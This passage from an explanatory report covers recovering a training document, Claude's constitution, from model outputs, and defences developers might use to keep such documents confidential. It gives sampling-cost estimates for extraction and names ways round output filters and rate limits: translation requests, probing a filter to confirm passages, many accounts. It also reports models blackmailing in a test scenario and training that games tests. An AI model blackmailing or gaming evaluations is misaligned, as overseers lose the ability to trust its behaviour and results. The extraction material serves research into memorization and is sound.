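There may not be a single correct original. Askell described the document as unfinished when it leaked, and training could have included more than one draft, as well as material that Claude models wrote about it. A recovered sentence might therefore match only one draft or combine two. Publishing the final version used for Opus 4.5 would resolve most of the disputed passages, but perhaps not every word.

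### What voting added

Weiss's consensus procedure is the best-known attempt to recover a training document by combining outputs, and it produced a text that Anthropic recognized. But the voting may not have been responsible, because single responses were already nearly identical before he began to vote, and other users got matching passages with no reported voting. No one appears to have published a single-query version of the document for comparison.

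If the differences between responses were random, a vote would have been worth the small expense. One of Weiss's first ten responses differed from the rest. If that rate applied to every 500-token passage, a single run of a 14,000-token document, which has 28 such passages, would contain about three passages with errors on the scale of a missing parenthetical. A majority vote of five independent responses would get each passage right more than 99% of the time, and the whole document would probably contain no errors.

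But Weiss ran the instances at a temperature of zero, where the differences between them are not random in this sense, so his vote probably returned little more than the greedy output, including its errors. The repeated segments are probably one of these errors, and the passage on erotic content is another if it is a false memory.

The requirement that enough instances agree may also have been useful for identifying uncertain words. Someone who recorded every place where the instances split could mark those places in the published document, so readers could see which words the model was only slightly more likely to produce than the alternatives.

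The step-by-step continuation probably mattered more than the vote. A service limits how much text it returns at once, and each recovered passage gave the model a longer stretch of the document to continue from. Continuing in this way recovered nearly all of *1984* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet without any votes, and Weiss's document is much shorter than a novel.

A fairly cheap experiment could separate what voting adds from what a single instance can recover alone, if Opus 4.5 still gives the same responses. A researcher would recover the document once with a single instance and once by consensus, then list every place where the results differ. Where the published constitution contains one of the two wordings verbatim, that wording is very likely the original, because an editor would rarely arrive at it by chance. If the two recovered texts differ in only a handful of places, voting added little,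 whichever is more accurate.

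## Can a developer keep a document confidential after training on it?

A developer can probably keep most of a document's exact wording out of a model's outputs, but only by planning the training for it. If the document describes good behavior, hiding its content is much harder, because the developer trains on it so that the model will follow it. Output filters, rate limits and other access restrictions mainly make extraction harder, and they help least with text that the model has memorized well.

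### Wording, content and existence

A developer might want to hide a document's wording, its content or the fact that it exists. Extraction reveals the wording. A model that can explain the document in its own words reveals the content. A successful membership test or a convincing mention by the model is enough to show that the document exists, although models also mention documents that don't exist.

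The content of an alignment document can leak even if the model never mentions the document. Someone who sends a model several hundred borderline requests can work out many of its rules from what it accepts and refuses.

Repetition and model size affect all three kinds of secrecy. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, short biographies and test questions into a public training corpus, each between 0 and 256 times, and trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on it. The larger models memorized more from the same number of copies. In one 8-billion-parameter model, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably raised its probability, but the model began to reproduce such passages word for word only at 16 copies. It can therefore take fewer copies to make a document's presence in the training data detectable than to make its wording extractable.

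When the training data contained 16 copies of a biography, an attacker who already knew most of the person's details could recover a missing one almost every time, while an attacker who knew only the name did much worse. By the same logic, a partial leak of a document makes the rest easier to recover.

### How a model learns from restatements

Developers don't have to train on a document itself. They can train on many other texts that explain, discuss or apply it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic does this with Claude's constitution:

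1. Claude lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts.
2. It divides each type into subtypes, which gives several thousand in total.
3. With the whole constitution in its input, Claude writes several documents of each subtype. The instructions ask for direct quotations where they would be natural and forbid invented facts about the constitution.
4. A new instance of Claude reviews each document and rewrites it.

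The resulting collection, which also includes fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems, has more than 300 million tokens. Anthropic trains the model on this collection before the model learns to hold conversations. In a fictional scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone, a large set of such documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The rate was still falling as the collection grew to 350 million tokens.

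A constitution's content is almost impossible to keep secret when the training is partly meant to teach the model that content. Kutasov and colleagues tested how well models could answer factual questions about the constitution, and models that did better also tended to behave better in the blackmail test. Reinforcement learning improved factual recall further. The researchers worry that a model might learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. A developer with a confidential document would have to treat the recitation itself as a leak.

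The quotations could also expose the constitution's wording. The collection is about 8,600 times as long as a constitution of 35,000 tokens. If quotations made up 1% of it, each sentence of the constitution would appear about 86 times on average. Anthropic has used these techniques on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so repeated quotation may help explain how Richard Weiss recovered so much text from that model.

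### Fewer copies

The simplest protection is to show the model the document less often. Wei and colleagues found that models memorized inserted texts less when the same number of copies appeared in a corpus of 500 billion tokens rather than 100 billion. They also found that a 1-billion-parameter model that saw the texts only in the first quarter of training had forgotten them by the end. A model of the same size that saw them only in the last quarter memorized more than one that saw them throughout.

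Neither remedy suits alignment documents very well. Developers use these documents late in training, when memorization is strongest, and Anthropic's results suggest that using less text would weaken their effect on behavior.

Likewise, training on fewer copies of a document only increases the number of samples needed to extract it. A determined person can draw several thousand samples for one passage, so the passage's extraction probability has to fall well below 0.001 before sampling is unlikely to recover it.

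Deduplication, which automatically removes repeated text from the training data, reduces the risk of exposure. According to *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), it lowered the share of sequences memorized from 3.6% to 1.2% among those that had appeared fewer than 35 times in the original data. It did not help with sequences that had appeared more than about 100 times, probably because slightly different copies survived. Repeated sampling would find those passages first, because each sample is most likely to reproduce them.

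Slightly different copies of a passage add nearly as much to memorization as exact ones. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) fine-tuned a small model on books into which they had inserted ten versions of a 100-token passage. When the versions were identical, a membership test that used the model's probabilities had an AUC of 0.90. When each new version had four tokens replaced, the AUC was still 0.87, compared with 0.59 for a single copy. Many deduplication programs remove only exact repeats of 50 tokens or more, so they would miss copies with four well-spaced replacements. *Merlin* (2026) cites an estimate from the same line of work that a near-duplicate adds about 80% as much to memorization as an exact copy.

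Deduplication takes few resources and often makes training more efficient. But a deduplication program with a 50-token threshold would miss successive drafts of an alignment document, which are near-duplicates, as well as shorter quotations. To find these, a developer would have to search for the document's sentences specifically.

### Paraphrases

Training only on paraphrases removes the exact text from the data while keeping its meaning. Wei and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite each biography in several ways and trained models on the paraphrases. Attackers could still recover the personal details. At high repetition, an attacker who knew only a person's name recovered more from the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases than from the one trained on exact copies. Paraphrasing can therefore make the content less secret, but the effect was uneven, since models trained on paraphrases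 failed to answer exam questions they had seen only in reworded form.

A document's wording is safer if the model trains on paraphrases instead, provided they aren't too close to the original. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that models could learn to produce a text exactly after training only on damaged versions of it, so changing a few words in each sentence may not be enough.

Many samples from such a model should agree on what the rules mean but word them differently. Grouping the outputs by meaning could therefore recover the substance of the document fairly well. Voting on exact wording would at best return the model's most common paraphrase.

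A developer that already generates documents about its rules would have little extra work to do. It would mainly have to ban direct quotations and check that none remain. It would then have to test whether the model behaves as well without them.

### Skipping tokens with Goldfish loss

In ordinary training, the model predicts every token of a text, and an error score called the loss determines how its weights change. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, leave a fraction 1/k of the tokens out of this score. The model still reads the skipped tokens as context for later ones, but it is never trained to predict them. When it later generates the passage, it has to guess each skipped token, and a wrong guess usually leads it away from the original text.

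The same tokens must be skipped in every copy of a passage, or the model would eventually learn every token from one copy or another. Whether a token is skipped therefore depends on a hash of the tokens just before it. A hash function turns any input into a random-looking number, but the same input always gives the same number, so a passage has the same gaps wherever it appears.

Hans and colleagues give the example of a 256-token passage in which the model assigns a probability of 0.999 to each token it was trained to predict. If training skips no tokens, one sample reproduces the passage 77.4% of the time. If training skips every third token and the model guesses each skipped token correctly with a probability of 0.95, the rate falls to 1.06%. A single attempt would usually fail, but 282 samples would have a 95% chance of including the passage. If the probability of guessing each skipped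 token is only 0.5, the rate is about 2 in 10<sup>26</sup>, and no practical number of samples would recover the passage. Skipping tokens therefore protects predictable text less, and stock phrases about honesty and safety get little protection.

In an extreme test, Hans and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 passes over the same 100 Wikipedia articles. The model memorized 84 of them word for word with ordinary loss and none with Goldfish loss at k = 4. A beam search that kept 30 partial texts still extracted little at k = 3, but it succeeded more often when training skipped fewer tokens.

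Leaving some tokens out of the training loss does not hide the fact that a model was trained on a document. A membership test that compared each text's probability under the model with its compressed size still identified well over 60% of the training texts at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Most tokens still count toward the loss, so most of the evidence of training remains.

Goldfish loss has also reduced memorization in larger models. In *Democratizing AI* (2025), models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters were trained further with half the tokens as gaps, and the rate of exact recitation fell to about the level for texts outside the experiment. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter model using Rouge-L, which is roughly the share of the original's tokens that the output contains in the right order. With ordinary loss, most test passages scored above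 0.95 after 128 exposures. With Goldfish loss, scores were always below 0.4.

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, used the method throughout the pretraining of Apertus, a family of open Swiss models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They skipped only 2% of tokens, deciding whether to skip each one based on the 50 tokens before it. To measure memorization, they inserted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books, up to 128 times. Even then, the 70-billion-parameter model's average Rouge-L score was 0.188 with greedy decoding and 0.180 with random sampling, compared with 0.178 and 0.175 for unseen passages.

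These results are impressive, but dilution in the 15-trillion-token training corpus may explain part of the effect, and there was no Apertus model trained with ordinary loss for comparison. The scores are also averages, so they don't show what the best of several hundred samples from one prefix would contain.

The failures in Apertus matter more for alignment documents. Of 10,672 test passages, 22 had a Rouge-L score of at least 0.7, and all came from widely copied works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution. Copies on the web differed in line breaks or spacing. A one-token difference changes the hash, so the gaps fell in different places from copy to copy and the model could learn the whole passage.

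Quotations in synthetic documents would cause the same problem. If a 40-token sentence appears in a thousand different articles, the 50 tokens before each of its tokens always include some of the surrounding article. The skipped tokens would therefore differ between articles, and the model would train on every token of the sentence hundreds of times. Hans and colleagues used only the previous 13 tokens, which would keep the skipped tokens the same across articles from the 14th token of the quotation onward. A developer that has the original document could go further and skip the same tokens wherever sentences from it appear.

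Skipping tokens during training moderately increases the amount of text needed. When Hans and colleagues skipped a quarter of the tokens, they needed 26.7 billion tokens of text to match ordinary training on 20 billion. Skipping 2% has only a minor effect. But in a document of rules, a skipped word could be "must" or "never", and the model would then have to learn from other texts how strict the rule is.

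### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only one of these protections that comes with a mathematical guarantee. During training, it limits how much any one example can change the model and adds random noise to every update. For any possible result of training, the guarantee says that

P(result with the example) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × P(result without it) + δ

where ε and δ are numbers that the developer chooses. Smaller values give stronger protection.

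Drawing many samples from the model cannot weaken this differential privacy guarantee, because it covers the trained weights and therefore everything computed from them. The guarantee also limits membership tests. With ε = 2 and a negligible δ, a test with a 5% false-positive rate can identify at most 37% of the protected examples.

Google trained a 1-billion-parameter model this way from the start, with ε = 2. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports that a test on about a million training passages detected no exact or approximate memorization. However, training this way made the model much less capable. It answered 11.2% of a set of trivia questions correctly, compared with 39.8% for the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. Google estimates that it is about as useful overall as ordinary models from about five years earlier.

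The guarantee also covers much less than a whole document. VaultGemma protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens. Repeated sequences count separately, and the values of ε add up across sequences. A 10,000-token document fills about ten sequences, so a single copy has an ε of 20, which allows some results to become almost 500 million times as likely as they would be without the document. If a developer repeats a document hundreds of times, the guarantee provides no meaningful protection, although the noise may still reduce memorization in practice.

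More fundamentally, differential privacy prevents a model from learning much from any small group of examples, but a developer wants the model to learn from the alignment document. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia articles about recent AI topics and had it write articles on those topics. After ordinary fine-tuning, 37.7% of its factual claims were correct. With differential privacy at ε = 8, 31.6% were correct, slightly below the 32.9% before fine-tuning. Models trained with differential privacy learned facts only if they recurred several times, and under strict privacy settings they did not learn facts even at the highest frequencies tested.

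The private models replaced facts with false ones instead of omitting them, and they tended to repeat the same errors. A model trained this way on a set of rules might therefore misstate the rules consistently, and a vote among its outputs would confirm the error. That would mislead anyone trying to extract the document, but it would also defeat the purpose of the training.

### Output filters

An output filter compares each response with the protected document and blocks it if the two share a long run of words. The filter requires no retraining, but it misses a great deal if it looks only for exact matches. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) reports that approximate memorization is roughly 24 times as common as exact memorization. A user can also ask for a translation, as Zhang and colleagues did when they extracted Claude's system prompt in several languages.

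Repeated sampling makes a filter less effective because each sample is another chance for a slightly altered passage to get through. A filter with looser matching catches more variants but also blocks harmless responses, especially if the document contains common phrases.

A visible filter can help an attacker who has a candidate passage but no other way to verify it. The attacker could ask the model to repeat the passage, and if the service blocks the response, the passage is probably genuine. A developer could reduce this risk by making blocked responses look like ordinary refusals.

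A developer can also intervene inside the model while it generates text. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) describes a method that does this when a comparison with a model less exposed to the text suggests that the model is reciting. In one test on Pythia 2.8B, the method reduced verbatim reproduction by 52.3 percentage points. The model may still paraphrase the text or reveal its ideas.

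### Prefilled responses

Some services let a user write the beginning of the model's reply, which the model then continues. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, a reference page for programmers, calls this prefill. Prefill helps control the format of a reply, but it can also help with extraction, because a user can start the reply with the text recovered so far and have the model continue it. This is close to the prefix-suffix test.

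Newer Claude models no longer let users prefill the start of a response for the model to continue. The software company Agno noted the change in *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), and according to Anthropic's reference page, unsupported models return an error. Anthropic gives no reason there, so the change is not evidence that it wanted to protect documents. A narrow exception lets a model continue a response that another Claude model cut short with a refusal.

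Anthropic sometimes discloses that it has restricted its interface to prevent copying. Its *Preserved thinking* explains that, on some newer models, users can no longer send back Claude's encrypted reasoning after editing the earlier part of the conversation. The stated purpose is to stop other developers from extracting that reasoning and training their own models on it.

Ending prefill probably makes extraction less convenient but doesn't prevent it, because a user can still paste a passage into an ordinary message and ask for the next one. Ahmed and colleagues got long stretches of novels from several models by asking them to continue. No published test seems to compare extraction from the same model with and without prefill.

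### What a rate limit would do

A rate limit caps the number of requests an account can make in a given time. Suppose a confidential document has 10,000 tokens, and someone tries to recover it in 200 chunks of 50 tokens, using each recovered chunk as the prefix for the next. The formula for repeated sampling gives the number of samples needed for a 95% chance of recovering each chunk. The last column assumes a limit of 1,000 requests a day.

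| Extraction probability of each chunk | Samples per chunk | Samples in all | Time for one account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.162 | 17 | 3,400 | 3.4 days |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 599,000 | about 20 months |

The limit hardly protects the first document, but it protects the second one well against a single account. However, 100 accounts could do the same work in about six days. Anthropic says operations to copy its models often use thousands of fake accounts, so a limit on each account is not enough unless the developer can recognize accounts that work together.

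If each chunk has a 95% chance of being recovered, about ten of the 200 will still be missing on average. A 95% chance of recovering all of them raises the totals to 9,400 samples for the first document and about 1.65 million for the second. A person who can recognize the right text will usually need fewer, because they can stop sampling each chunk once that text appears. This takes an average of about 1,200 samples for the first document and 200,000 for the second.

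All these figures depend on having a verifier, because the next chunk requires the correct prefix and only about three of the samples for each chunk are correct. Continuing from every candidate would soon become impossible, since 17 candidates per chunk would produce more than 24 million possible texts after six chunks. Without a verifier, the person has to rely on voting.

Rate limits barely protect a document that the model has memorized well enough to reproduce under greedy decoding. Weiss needed only about $70 in credits to recover 14,000 tokens, and a limit strict enough to stop him would also have stopped many ordinary customers. Access restrictions do not apply to a model whose weights are public.

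### Reasons for secrecy and for publication

A well-written alignment document takes a lot of work, and a competitor could copy it. Barbero and colleagues raise this concern about post-training data in general. The concern seems weaker for statements of principle, since Anthropic has published its constitution and much of the procedure for training on it. A competitor would gain more from the finished training examples than from the principles.

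A better reason for confidentiality is to prevent people or models from gaming tests. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the models could not recognize it. They also found that training on close imitations of the test scenarios improved the test results without improving behavior on a broader set of checks. If detailed test descriptions enter the training data, a model may look safer than it is. Users who know the exact conditions for an exception can also pretend to meet them.

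Developers can also reasonably keep drafts private. A draft may contain wording that its authors have already rejected, and readers may mistake that wording for company policy. The dispute over the passage on erotic content in Weiss's text shows how this can happen.

Secrecy makes it hard to hold a developer accountable. When a model refuses a request or takes a side, people outside the company can't tell whether it is following its instructions or malfunctioning unless they know the instructions. They also can't criticize a rule they have never read. These objections are strongest for models that many people rely on.

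Publishing a document also helps correct errors in leaked versions, as Anthropic's release of its constitution partly did for Weiss's text. A developer that expects its document to leak has to compare publishing it with the likely alternative, an inaccurate version that the developer can correct only by revealing more.

Developers seem to have a stronger case for publishing general principles than for hiding them, because people can infer much of their content from the model's behavior anyway. The case for secrecy is strongest for tests, methods of detecting misuse, and unfinished text.

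### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

OpenAI published the first version of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in May 2024, well before Anthropic released the current constitution. Both companies let anyone reuse their text freely. The Model Spec consists mainly of rules. It ranks instructions by who gave them and illustrates many rules with sample conversations that show good and bad responses. Anthropic's constitution has a few firm rules but consists mostly of explanations meant to help Claude judge cases that no rule covers.

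OpenAI keeps dated versions of the Model Spec online, so readers can trace changes in wording. Anthropic's promise covers only the current version of its constitution, and the company has not published the draft it used for Claude Opus 4.5.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes all of its guidelines for its models. OpenAI says that the public Model Spec may leave out some details, and Anthropic gives Claude more specific guidelines in addition to the constitution. OpenAI has also described deliberative alignment, a method that teaches reasoning models its safety specifications and trains them to recall the relevant parts before answering. Such a model could conceivably reveal unpublished rules too. For both companies, extraction is now most interesting where the training text might differ from the public version, but outsiders have no original to check the extracted text against in those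 cases.

### Documents that can stay out of training

A document can shape a model without being in its training data. Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude extra instructions about ethics while it wrote sample responses, then deleted the instructions before training on the responses. With the best set of instructions, this training reduced the rate of misaligned behavior in their tests from 22% to about 3%, compared with 15% when the responses were written without extra instructions.

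In a similar experiment with the constitution, Claude rewrote answers to users who asked for advice on ethical dilemmas, reading the relevant section as it rewrote each one. Training on the rewritten answers reduced the misalignment rate to about 1%, compared with 19% without the rewriting step. The model learned from answers that reflected the constitution but did not need to quote it.

Training a model on example answers instead of the document itself may be the most practical way to protect the document's wording. Repeated sampling cannot recover sentences the model never saw, except for phrases that appear in the answers, and a developer can search for those before training. The document's content would still show in the model's behavior. The model may also be less well aligned, since Kutasov and colleagues got their best results by combining examples with documents that explain the principles.

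Some documents never need to enter the training data, including held-out test questions, rules for detecting misuse, and the notes behind a draft. Scoring guides can also stay out, because in reinforcement learning a separate model can grade answers against a guide, so that the model in training receives only the scores. The training questions are more exposed because a model can memorize them, as Barbero and colleagues found.

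A developer can put rules that apply to only one product, or that change often, in the system prompt. Users may extract the prompt, but the developer can replace it the same day. A document in a model's weights generally stays there until the developer retrains or withdraws the model. Anthropic, for example, plans to retire Claude Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027.
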